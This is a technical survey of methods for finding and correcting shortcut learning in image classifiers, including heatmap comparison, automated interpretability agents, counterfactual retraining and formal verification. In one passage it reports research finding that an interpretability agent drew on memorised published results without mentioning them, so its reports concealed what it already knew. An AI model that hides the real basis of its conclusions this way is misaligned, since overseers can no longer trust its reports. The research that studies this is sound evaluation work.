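A signal that people can't see may be a harmful shortcut or real medical information. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) describes networks that predict heart disease risk from photographs of the retina, and others that predict patients' pain from knee X-rays. The knee X-ray networks offered a way to reduce racial differences in pain that doctors could not explain. A hidden signal can also be harmless, for instance if a network encodes it without using it, or uses it only to correct for a scanner's exposure.

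Suppose that at one hospital, 30% of patients with a faint texture in their X-rays have a disease, compared with 10% of patients without the texture. A network trained there will learn to give patients with the texture a higher probability of disease. If the disease causes the texture, this improves the diagnosis. But if the texture comes from a portable scanner that the hospital uses for its sickest patients, the network has learned a shortcut. If another hospital uses the portable scanner for everyone and 20% of its patients have the disease, the network would overestimate the risk for every patient there.

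The X-rays and heatmaps at the first hospital could be identical in both cases. The cases differ in why the texture goes with the disease, and the images don't contain that information, so an inspector needs evidence from elsewhere.

| Evidence | Harmful shortcut | Real information | Harmless signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the signal and keep the rest of the image | Predictions change | Predictions change | Little or no change in predictions |
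| Test where the signal has a different link with disease | Errors increase | The link with disease persists | Errors stay about the same |
| Image the same patient with other settings | Predictions may change | Predictions should stay similar | Predictions stay similar |
| Investigate the cause | Hospital practice or selection of patients | A disease process, or later outcomes that confirm the prediction | No effect on the diagnosis |

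Each kind of evidence has gaps. The same shortcut may be present in images from two hospitals, and a poorer scanner may not show a real sign of disease. Taking extra X-rays exposes patients to radiation, so investigators may have to use existing repeat images or reprocess the raw data with different settings.

A signal spread over the whole image is especially difficult to weaken. Sutariya and Petersen tried two changes to chest X-rays, cropping them to the lungs and blacking out everything outside the lungs. On images from another hospital, cropping lowered the AUC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely affected the AUC for diagnosis (0.742 to 0.738). Blacking out lowered the AUC for race more, to 0.566, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis to 0.696. On images from the original hospital, neither change clearly reduced the information about race.

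A correction that works at one hospital can also fail at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared their networks' fairness at the training hospital and elsewhere for 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. In five of these combinations, the networks that were fairer at the training hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere.

### OSCAR: comparing the heatmaps of three models

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) propose OSCAR, a six-step method for signals that a person may not recognise in a heatmap, in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. The investigator must suspect a particular attribute, such as sex, and know its value for each image.

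1. The investigator takes the model under test and trains two others. A baseline model learns the same task from data in which the attribute is balanced across the labels. An attribute model learns to predict the attribute itself.
2. Software computes a heatmap for every test image and each of the three models.
3. It divides each heatmap into regions and ranks them by average importance, with 1 as the most important.
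4. For each model, it takes the median rank of every region over all the images. The result is one list of ranks per model.
5. It removes from the test model's and the attribute model's lists whatever a straight-line fit to the baseline's list can predict. It then calculates the correlation between the two sets of remainders, called the partial correlation.
6. It maps how much each region contributes to that correlation.

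Suppose an investigator suspects that a bone-age network uses sex, and divides the hand X-ray into four regions.

| | Wrist | Fingers | Palm | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribute model's rank | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Test model's rank | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Attribute model's remainder | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Test model's remainder | 0.4 | −1.2 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

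The test model's remainders are exactly 0.8 times those of the attribute model, which predicts sex, so the partial correlation is 1. Wherever the test model departs from the baseline, the attribute model departs in the same direction. The fingers and the palm each contribute 45% of the correlation. But both models rank the palm lower than the baseline would suggest, so a region can be bright on the final map because the models use it less. An investigator should check the ranks before concluding that the shortcut lies in a bright region.

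#### What the method found

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, with sex as the suspected attribute. For faces and chest X-rays, they made sex match the label in 9,950 of 10,000 training images. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the three tasks. As the researchers added images that broke the link, the correlation fell towards zero for chest X-rays and below zero for faces. The maps highlighted the lower face in the photographs but were spread over much of the chest X-rays.

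The method was also better than a probe at distinguishing the features a model uses from those it only encodes. For one type of network, a probe recovered sex from the biased chest X-ray model with an AUC of 0.924, and from the balanced baseline with almost the same AUC, 0.909. Yet the biased model was much less accurate on its worst group of patients.

The researchers tested the maps by reducing the influence of the suspected regions inside the network and increasing that of regions linked to the task. On faces, this raised one network's accuracy for the worst group from 21% to 75%, while shuffled maps left it at 21% on average. On chest X-rays, the same type of network improved only from 26% to 30%, and another became slightly worse. The evidence that OSCAR finds the right regions is strong for faces, where people can see the cues, but weak for the hidden signal in X-rays.

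#### How far doubts about heatmaps apply

OSCAR depends on heatmaps, which may mark whatever stands out in an image. Comparing three models on the same images should cancel much of this effect, since an edge that every heatmap marks will also appear in the baseline's ranks. But it can't recover a signal that the attribution method misses in the test model or the attribute model. Two heatmaps can also agree when the models use different features, because one region can contain many features.

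The statistical test may also overstate the significance of its results. It shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but the main experiments used Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid makes neighbouring regions share much of their information. Achara and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and note that the images must be roughly aligned. A high partial correlation is a good reason to test the attribute by experiment, but it can't reveal a signal that nobody has labelled.

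### Restricting a model to features that people can name

Developers could avoid some of these problems by building models that use only features people recognise. One approach, adversarial training, discourages non-robust features but can reduce accuracy. In an experiment by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs fell from about 95% to 87%. Robust features can also be shortcuts. A hospital tag, for example, remains recognisable after tiny pixel changes, and Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were unusually sensitive to noise in the background.

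A concept bottleneck model imposes a stricter limit: one part of the network estimates a list of named features, and a second part predicts the label from that list alone. For bone age, the list might include whether the growth plates in the fingers have closed. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested this design on identifying bird species and grading the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays. The error rate for birds was 17.5% with a standard network, 19.9% when they trained the two parts of the bottleneck model together, and 24.0% when they trained them separately. For knees, restricting the network did not increase the error.

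The loss depends on whether the list includes the features that matter for the task. A list based on existing medical knowledge, for example, would leave out any unknown sign of pain in a knee X-ray. People also have to label the listed features in the training images.

Hidden signals can still leak through the list. The first part usually outputs probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. It could give an 80% chance of open growth plates for one X-ray and 83% for another that contains a hidden signal, and the second part could learn to use the difference. In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits. They trained the first part to recognise only 4s and 5s, then used its probabilities to predict whether other digits were odd or even. Correct yes-or-no answers would have been the same for all of those other digits, yet the predictions were well above chance.

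Rounding each probability to yes or no limits the leak, because ten such answers can form only 1,024 combinations, but it may reduce accuracy. Rounding also can't prevent the first part from using a shortcut to estimate a named feature. On the tagged bone-age collection, a bottleneck network could learn to output "growth plates open" whenever it detects the tag, because the growth plates are still open in pre-puberty hands. The inspector would see a sound medical reason for the prediction, and would have to paste the tag into an older patient's X-ray to discover that the network was relying on the tag.

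## Automated searches for hidden reliance

An investigator can test within minutes whether a model relies on a hospital tag, but only after someone suspects that it does. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search for cues worth testing. Simpler methods sort heatmaps, errors or internal features so that a person has less to look through. More ambitious methods use AI agents that propose a cue, make images to test it, and revise the proposal.

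### Grouping thousands of heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in the same study that exposed the copyright tag on horse photographs. Software computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class and shrinks the maps to one small size. It then links similar maps and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. From these links it computes a list of numbers, called eigenvalues, with one value close to zero for each well-separated group. If the list begins 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.40, the jump after the fourth value suggests four groups. A person then looks at a few maps from each group.

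For the older of the two horse classifiers, SpRAy found four groups. One marked the horse and rider, and another marked hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two marked the copyright tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that had seemed sound on horses. The network accepted only square images, so software padded the borders of other photographs. On aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing the shortcut. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly.

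SpRAy searches for differences within a class, which could be a weakness when it is applied to the bone-age network. Every pre-puberty X-ray in the network's training collection carries the tag, so the heatmaps might form a single group, with no jump to draw attention to the corner. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort images by whether they contained a shortcut, and found that it worked poorly with complex features and very small groups.

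### Searching among the errors

Software can also look for groups of images on which a model often fails. If a network misclassifies 5% of all X-rays but 50% of those from one scanner, that scanner is worth investigating. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) describes an earlier method called Barlow, which uses decision trees to find combinations of internal features that go with many errors.

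A search for a model's errors can miss a shortcut, because a shortcut often leads the model to the right answer. The bone-age network's reliance on the tag would show up as errors only if the test images included X-rays that break the pattern, such as tagged images of older children.

A search through many groups of images will also find some with high error rates by chance. If the true error rate is 5% everywhere, about 14 of every 1,000 random groups of 40 images will have an error rate of 15% or more. An investigator should therefore check any suspicious group on new images.

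Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, widens the search to images that the model nearly gets wrong. His method, MD-PEEL, compares the model's errors and near-errors with the images it classifies correctly and most confidently. A vision-language model captions both sets, and software looks for concepts that are more common in one set than in the other. A language model turns these differences into hypotheses about context, such as "the background is water", and the method tests each hypothesis by editing images.

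On a dataset of bird photographs with planted backgrounds and watermarks, MD-PEEL identified both cues. It also identified the background and a nearby object in a dataset of car pictures, and gender in a dataset of faces labelled by hair colour. Alavi scored one run on each of five datasets against a list of keywords fixed in advance. The method succeeded on four datasets when the list was applied leniently and on two when it was applied strictly. The difference was mostly due to plurals.

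The editing test initially wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. The images in both sets were extreme, so any large change to them affected the result. When Alavi compared each edit with a placebo of the same kind, the false confirmations fell to zero. He introduced this comparison after seeing the problem, so it still needs testing on new collections.

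### Ranking internal features for people to label

Singla and Feizi avoided the dependence on errors by asking which internal features contribute most to a class, whether or not the prediction is right. They used a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, because the units of such networks are often easier for people to recognise. The importance of unit j for class i is

IVᵢⱼ = r̄ⱼ(i) · wᵢⱼ

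where r̄ⱼ(i) is the unit's average activity on images that the network assigns to class i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight from the unit to that class's score. A unit with an average activity of 2 and a weight of 0.3 has an importance of 0.6, and so ranks above one with an activity of 0.5 and a weight of 1.

The network has 2,048 units in its last internal layer, and the researchers studied 232 ImageNet classes, which makes about 475,000 class-unit pairs. They kept only the top five units for each class, or 1,160 pairs. For each pair, five crowd workers decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The workers saw the five images that activated the unit most, heatmaps of those images, and versions altered to activate the unit more strongly.

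The majority chose a separate object or the background for 160 of the 1,160 pairs, spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they did so for all five units. Software then extended this small number of human judgements to thousands of images. For each pair, it found 65 images in which the unit was highly active and used the unit's activity to outline the feature. In a second survey, workers agreed for 152 of the 160 pairs that, among these images, those with the highest and lowest activity showed the same feature.

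Singla and Feizi tested whether ordinary networks relied on these features by adding noise to the outlined regions. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the clean images of drakes (male ducks). Noise on features such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some feature of the object.

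The method leaves out features ranked below fifth. Workers found more spurious features in fourth and fifth place than higher up, so a longer list would probably have exposed more of them. Choosing units from an adversarially trained network may also exclude cues that only ordinary networks use. Singla and Feizi add that the method might not find signals without a clear location, such as a patient's race or sex.

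Two methods from 2026 try to remove the need for human labelling. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a way to search a vision transformer for features that contribute strongly to a class but seldom appear with that class in a broader mix of image collections. It reports spurious cues for freight cars and hummingbirds. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a way to search for suspicious directions in a model's internal values without bias labels. Suppressing these directions improved accuracy on the worst-affected groups of bird and face images, which is better evidence of reliance than a plausible label.

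### An agent that runs its own experiments

The methods above choose from features already present in a collection or a network, but an automated interpretability agent can make new images to test an idea. MAIA (2024) did this with a language model that wrote and ran small programs. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) extends MAIA into SAIA, which tests its conclusion and starts again if the test fails.

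The user gives SAIA a vision model and an object, such as "teddy bear". SAIA can send images to the model and read the scores, but does not look at the model's internal activity. It also has tools to retrieve the real images with the highest scores, generate an image from a text description, edit an image as instructed, describe what several images have in common, and keep a log.

SAIA first lists several hypotheses and writes code to test them. It might generate images of teddy bears in different rooms, or change only the season or the colour of an object in one photograph. After each experiment it reads the scores, updates its list, and decides whether to continue. In one run it concluded that the model scored teddy bears higher in educational settings.

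A separate language model then writes 20 image descriptions from that conclusion. Ten describe teddy bears in educational settings, which should score high, and ten describe teddy bears elsewhere, which should score low. An image generator draws each description, and the vision model scores the images. If the two groups' average scores differ enough, SAIA stops. In this run they did not, and images of children playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA began a new round with that hypothesis.

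Li and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds, although most runs stopped after two to four. If no conclusion passes, SAIA returns the one that best matched the model's behaviour. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

#### Working out a predictiveness score

The researchers compared SAIA with other methods using a predictiveness score, which again requires ten images expected to score high and ten expected to score low. Suppose an agent concludes that a bird detector prefers beaches. If nine of the ten beach images score high and eight of the ten other images score low, the description is right for 17 of the 20 images. Its predictiveness score is therefore 0.85, compared with an average of 0.5 for a useless description.

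Twenty images give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.97 for a score of 17 out of 20. Repeated attempts also make a high score more likely by chance. A useless description has about a 2% chance of scoring 0.75 or more, but the best of ten useless descriptions has about a 19% chance. An investigator should therefore test the agent's final description on images that were not used to choose it.

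### Results on planted reliance

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 130 object detectors with 18 kinds of planted reliance. These included five colours, two materials, six settings, and the age or gender of a person near the object. In each detector, one program recognises the object and another checks for the planted attribute. If the attribute is missing, the detector lowers its score.

The researchers define α, which controls the size of this reduction, inconsistently. They write that the detector multiplies the score by α, but also that a higher α means stronger reliance. Multiplying a score of 0.8 by 0.9 would only reduce it to 0.72, which would indicate very weak reliance. Their appendix is inconsistent too, calling α = 1 "no discount" but reporting that accuracy collapses as α rises above 0.5. The main results make sense if the multiplier is 1 − α, so that an α of 0.9 reduces a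 score of 0.8 to 0.08 and an α of 0.5 reduces it to 0.4.

SAIA's predictiveness score rose over the rounds at both settings and approached the score of the true description. Its final score was well above those of MAIA, which had the same tools and language model, and a method that only described the highest-scoring images. SAIA also beat the best of ten separate MAIA-style runs, so the improvement did not come only from having more attempts.

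This comparison somewhat favours SAIA, because SAIA revises its answer using a test very similar to the one that grades it. In a different check, GPT-4 chose which of two descriptions was closer to the true one. In one set of comparisons, it chose SAIA's description over those of the three other methods 59–62% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

The benchmark is also easier in one respect than an audit of a real network, because each fault can be described clearly in words. Li and colleagues added the reliance as a rule on top of a working detector. A shortcut learned in training may depend on several properties at once and may have no name.

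#### Two cues at once

The researchers built ten more detectors with two planted cues each. Five gave a high score only if both cues were present, as with a wooden bench on a beach. The other five gave a high score if either cue was present, as with a wooden bench in a city or a metal bench on a beach.

| | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues needed, SAIA | 80% | 20% | 0% |
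| Both cues needed, MAIA | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Either cue enough, SAIA | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Either cue enough, MAIA | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Each row covers only five detectors, so 80% is four detectors and 20% is one. The 95% intervals for SAIA's two success rates are about 28–99% and 1–72%, which leaves the difference between them uncertain, but there is good reason to expect one. If either cue is enough to trigger the detector, removing the beach from a picture of a wooden bench doesn't change the detector's output, and an agent could wrongly conclude that the setting doesn't matter. SAIA's final answer for this detector was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

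### Reliance found in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues then used SAIA on two widely used models without planted faults. SAIA reported that CLIP's image encoder associates teachers with classrooms and scientists with traditional laboratories. It also reported that YOLOv8, trained to detect objects for automated driving, scores pedestrians higher near a crosswalk and cyclists higher when they are seen from behind or at 45 degrees.

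The researchers checked these descriptions on real photographs that either had or lacked the reported cue. The table gives the average scores.

| Object and model | Generated, with cue | Generated, without | Real, with cue | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, CLIP | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Scientist, CLIP | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Wine glass, CLIP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
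| Cyclist, YOLOv8 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Pedestrian, YOLOv8 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All the differences are in the expected direction, but CLIP's are smaller in real photographs, and its difference for wine glasses there is only 0.01. CLIP's score measures how well an image fits a phrase, and a laboratory is arguably part of what makes a picture fit "scientist".

The pedestrian result matters more for safety, since a car must also detect people who cross elsewhere. It does not show how much the crosswalk itself contributes to detection, because people on crosswalks may also appear larger in photographs or have fewer parked cars in front of them. A stronger test would erase the stripes from the same photographs and measure how many pedestrians YOLOv8 then misses.

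### Newer models and newer searches

SAIA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that newer ones replaced long ago. A current model would probably design better experiments, so SAIA's results are a poor guide to what an agent could achieve today. MAIA is still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a version that labels visual concepts using a language model small enough to run locally, and that must give its answer after 25 rounds.

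*SPELUNKA* (2026) extends the search to vision-language models, which have no fixed list of classes, and looks for associations without a task or labels. In a collection of face photographs, it found that a model associated smiling with being a "good person". Of 15 sizeable associations that could be checked on a second collection of faces, 14 had the same direction there. This suggests that the associations come more from the models than from one collection, although the effects may have differed in size.

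Better access to a model's internals may help agents less than expected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that current tools for reading internal activity, including ones that answer questions about it in words, have not clearly improved interpretability agents. Some agents, such as SAIA, use only the model's behaviour.

### Errors of the automated investigator

#### Images that do not match the instructions

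Poor images make an agent's experiment unreliable. Li and colleagues tested how SAIA handles them by replacing half of its image descriptions with blank ones, so that the generator drew unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and then ignored the pictures or changed its approach. In the other 20%, it apparently used the unrelated pictures as evidence.

They also biased the image generator while SAIA studied a tie detector that responded more strongly to ties on men. SAIA found this reliance at every level of generator bias, but it took more rounds when the generator produced mostly pictures of men, because the agent had few other pictures to compare them with.

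In Alavi's experiments, automatic edits often failed unnoticed. An AI system checked every generated edit, but only 14–43% of the accepted edits meant to change the background switched it to the other type. A negative result from such an edit is therefore weak evidence about the model. In another experiment, a network that proposed edits painted over the object itself, and the automatic checker accepted 79–92% of these edits.

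A general image generator might draw growth plates in a hand X-ray that no radiologist would accept, and those errors could themselves change the model's prediction. The generator also needs a description in words, so an agent that relies on it is poorly suited to finding signals that radiologists cannot see or name.

#### Hypotheses drawn from familiar biases

A language model tends to propose biases that were described in its training text. SAIA scored lower on detectors with unusual preferences, such as one that favoured aprons worn by men, and Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors were the reason. Their instructions to SAIA list types of bias and give white dogs and surfboards on beaches as examples. The benchmark contains detectors that prefer white objects and beach settings, so the instructions may have helped SAIA find those preferences.

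An agent may even know the answer beforehand. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the parts of small language models, and compared its explanations with published ones for six tasks. The agent did fairly well, but when the researchers asked Claude directly about one of the tasks, it recited the published findings, down to the position of individual components. The agent had not mentioned these findings during its analysis and mostly avoided the published terms, so a reader of its reports would not have noticed that it knew them.

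To test whether the agent used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of each result was shuffled, so memory alone did not explain the agent's success. A similar control would be useful for SAIA. If its agent receives scores in random order and still reports that a bird detector scores birds higher on beaches, the idea came from the language model, not the detector.

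Published explanations can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but Haklay and colleagues found that it attended most strongly to that word in only 42% of 150 texts. Planted faults avoid this problem because the researchers know what they planted.

#### Stopping at the first cue

SAIA stops as soon as one description predicts the scores well enough, even if other cues remain. Alavi shows how several cues can also make one another harder to detect. He trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs in pictures with eight planted shortcuts, including a corner patch, a colour tint and a border. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the predicted class, because the other seven still supported the original class. A search that counted changed predictions therefore found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes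 in the score found all eight.

An agent should therefore record the scores as well as the predicted class, and keep searching after its first discovery. For the bone-age network, it could hold the tag fixed and test the scanner's contrast, the left-or-right marker and the crop, separately and in pairs.

#### Faulty labels

Many automatic methods end with one language model naming a feature and another grading the name. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *DECODE* that errors can pass through both steps unnoticed. Their system helps experts examine 16,384 entries of a sparse autoencoder for a language model. It compares explanations from three language models, grades each explanation in three ways, and then directs the expert to the most informative cases.

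A fault can lie in an entry or in its label. Two entries may divide one concept arbitrarily, or an entry may respond to unrelated things, and changing the label fixes neither problem. In other cases the entry is sound, but its label leaves out a pattern in the spelling or topic of the text. Agreement between the three models makes a label more credible, although all three can miss the same pattern. For X-rays, all three might label an entry "hand" when it responds only to hands beside a certain style of lettering.

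Kim and colleagues argue that this process still needs people because researchers have no known correct explanation of an entry to check its label against. They intend their system for a first diagnosis, before researchers use the labels for other work such as a safety audit. Their case study used a language model, so it gives no direct evidence about labels for vision networks.

### Correcting a model and testing it again

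Once a search has found a shortcut, a developer can retrain the model and search again. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) combines the two steps in a method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD).

A generator changes an image slightly until the classifier gives a different answer. A teacher, who may be a person, then decides whether the change affected the evidence the classifier should use. For example, the generator might change a prediction from pre-puberty to late puberty by removing only the hospital tag. The teacher sees that the bones have not changed, so the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. After many such additions, the tag no longer predicts the class in the training data, and the developer retrains the network.

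The teacher does not need to know about the tag beforehand, because the generated image shows what the classifier responded to. These images can also reveal changes that a heatmap shows poorly, such as a change in an object's size or colour, or the absence of a feature. The method still works only if the generator can draw the cue and the teacher can see it.

CFKD measures progress by "feedback accuracy", the share of generated images in which the teacher agrees that the proper evidence changed. If a radiologist acting as the teacher accepts 60 of 200 images before retraining and 170 of 200 afterwards, feedback accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.85. Ordinary validation accuracy might not show the improvement if the validation images contain the same shortcut.

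Bender and colleagues report that CFKD outperformed the alternatives on five datasets. Human teachers are impractical for thousands of images, so the method also allows artificial teachers, such as a second model trained on data without the shortcut. A developer who already had such data would need the method less.

#### Comparing correction methods

In April 2026 Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other correction methods in cases where training images were scarce, the shortcut matched the label almost perfectly, and the validation images had the same flaw. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, and CFKD was the most consistent. Both researchers had helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by another group would be stronger evidence.

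The other four methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender ran each method twice, once with the correct labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which was less useful because it had difficulty with small groups. Choosing the best version of a corrected model was unreliable too. If the validation set has only four images for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy on that group can change only in steps of 25 percentage points, and one correct guess can determine which version a developer keeps.

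#### When fixing one shortcut exposes another

A correction can also make a model worse on some images. Suppose the bones contribute 2 to the score of the correct class, the tag contributes 1.5 when it points to that class, and the scanner's contrast subtracts 3 when it points to another. When both of these conditions hold, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the prediction is correct. If retraining removes the tag's influence, the total becomes −1 and the prediction is wrong. The worst case, in which both the tag and the contrast point to the wrong class, still improves from −2.5 to −1.

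Alavi derived this pattern for a simple linear model and then observed it in a network trained on bird photographs. Correcting reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images with a misleading watermark. Correcting reliance on the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images with a misleading background. But accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 66.5% to 93.4% or 85.8% with one correction, depending on the cue, and to 98.2% with both. A retest should therefore report accuracy separately for each combination of known cues.

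The quality of the edits matters as much as the discovery. The next table gives MD-PEEL's worst-group accuracy in per cent. The middle column shows results when the method selected from edits that already existed for each collection, and the last column shows results when it had to generate them.

| Images and shortcuts | No correction | Existing edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, background and watermark | 66.5 | 98.0 | 78.9 |
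| Birds, background | 74.1 | 93.5 | 80.0 |
| Cars, background and nearby object | 20.0 | 94.1 | 72.0 |
| Faces, gender | 44.8 | – | 42.8 |

Bad edits can undo a correction. In the first bird collection, Alavi corrected only the reliance on the background and let 5% of the edits swap the bird for one of the other class without changing the label. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A person should therefore inspect a random sample of accepted edits before anyone retrains the model on them.

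Alavi also proposes an upper bound on the error of the corrected model. Leaving out the allowances for sampling, it is

error on ordinary images + (share of edits that change the prediction) / (1 − share of faulty edits)

where the second term uses the worst type of edit. If a network errs on 2% of ordinary X-rays, edits change 4% of its predictions, and an audit shows that at most 6% of the edits are faulty, the bound is 2% + 4%/0.94, or about 6.3%. In the bird experiment, the full bound was 7.8–8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6–1.8%.

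The bound assumes that the checker does not selectively reject edits that would have changed the prediction. It also applies only to single edits of the listed types. A bone-age network could satisfy the bound for tags, markers and crops, and still fail when two of them change together or when a new scanner adds a texture that no search proposed.

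## Proving properties of a vision network

Every test described so far runs a network on a finite number of images. Formal verification uses software to prove mathematically that a network meets a specification for every input in a set, even an infinite one. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) states the task as deciding whether a property P holds for a network F at every input z in a set X.

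Suppose hospital tags always lie within a corner of 40 by 20 pixels. With 256 brightness levels, those 800 pixels have more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ possible contents, and an investigator who pastes in tags can try only a few. A verifier could instead let every pixel in the corner vary freely between black and white, hold the rest of the X-ray fixed, and try to prove that the predicted class never changes. A successful proof would cover every tag that fits in the corner, including styles no hospital has used. If the network relies on the tag, the proof would fail because some tag in that corner changes the class.

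Such a proof covers one X-ray. The investigator would have to repeat it for others, and would again need a sample to estimate the share of X-rays for which it succeeds.

### Bounding the output

The simplest verifiers use intervals. They start with the lowest and highest value of each pixel and compute, layer by layer, a lowest and highest value for every unit. The true output must lie within the final interval, but the interval can be much too wide.

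Let x lie in [0.4, 0.6], and let a small network compute

max(0, x) − max(0, x) + 0.1

The output is always 0.1, and the verifier has to prove that it is positive. Each of the two max terms lies in [0.4, 0.6]. Interval arithmetic treats them as varying independently, so its lower bound is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1 and its upper bound is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. This interval includes negative numbers, so the proof fails.

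Linear bounds solve this by expressing each unit in terms of the shared input. Because x is positive throughout the interval, max(0, x) equals x. The output is then x − x + 0.1, and the x terms cancel, leaving 0.1. Real networks contain many such cancellations because many units respond to the same pixels.

A unit whose input can be negative or positive is harder, since max(0, x) then has a bend. If x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the verifier encloses the bend between two straight lines:

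αx ≤ max(0, x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The choice of α affects the result. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and the output is max(0, x) − 0.5x + 0.1. With α = 0, the lower bound is −0.5x + 0.1, which falls to −0.4 at x = 1. With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the lower bound is 0.1, which proves that the output is positive. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good values of α by gradient ascent.

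For a classifier, the verifier computes a lower bound on the gap between the score of the predicted class and the highest score of any other class. If this bound is above zero, the prediction is the same for every input in the set.

### Splitting into cases

In a large network, even the best straight lines often leave the bound below zero. The verifier then divides the problem into cases. In the last example with α = 0, it could consider x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately. When x ≥ 0, max(0, x) is x and the output is 0.5x + 0.1. When x ≤ 0, max(0, x) is 0 and the output is −0.5x + 0.1. The output is at least 0.1 in both cases, so the property holds.

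This procedure is called branch and bound. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes it as a loop over a list of unresolved cases. For each case, the verifier searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in the set that changes the prediction. If it finds none, it computes the bound. If the bound is positive, the case is settled. Otherwise, the verifier splits the case in two and adds both halves to the list. The property is proved when the list is empty.

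With k undecided units there are up to 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a billion for 30 units. The general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast on every network. In practice verifiers have a time limit and return a proof, a counterexample, or no answer. Getting no answer does not mean that the network is faulty.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and all tools run on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the 2025 competition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eight teams entered and one withdrew, and there were 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The largest vision network was VGGNet-16, with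 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values.

The 2026 competition was larger. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 tools on 24 regular sets of problems, with six more sets in an extended track. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

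The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six sets of vision problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two ResNets, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
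| Reduced YOLO object detector | – | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

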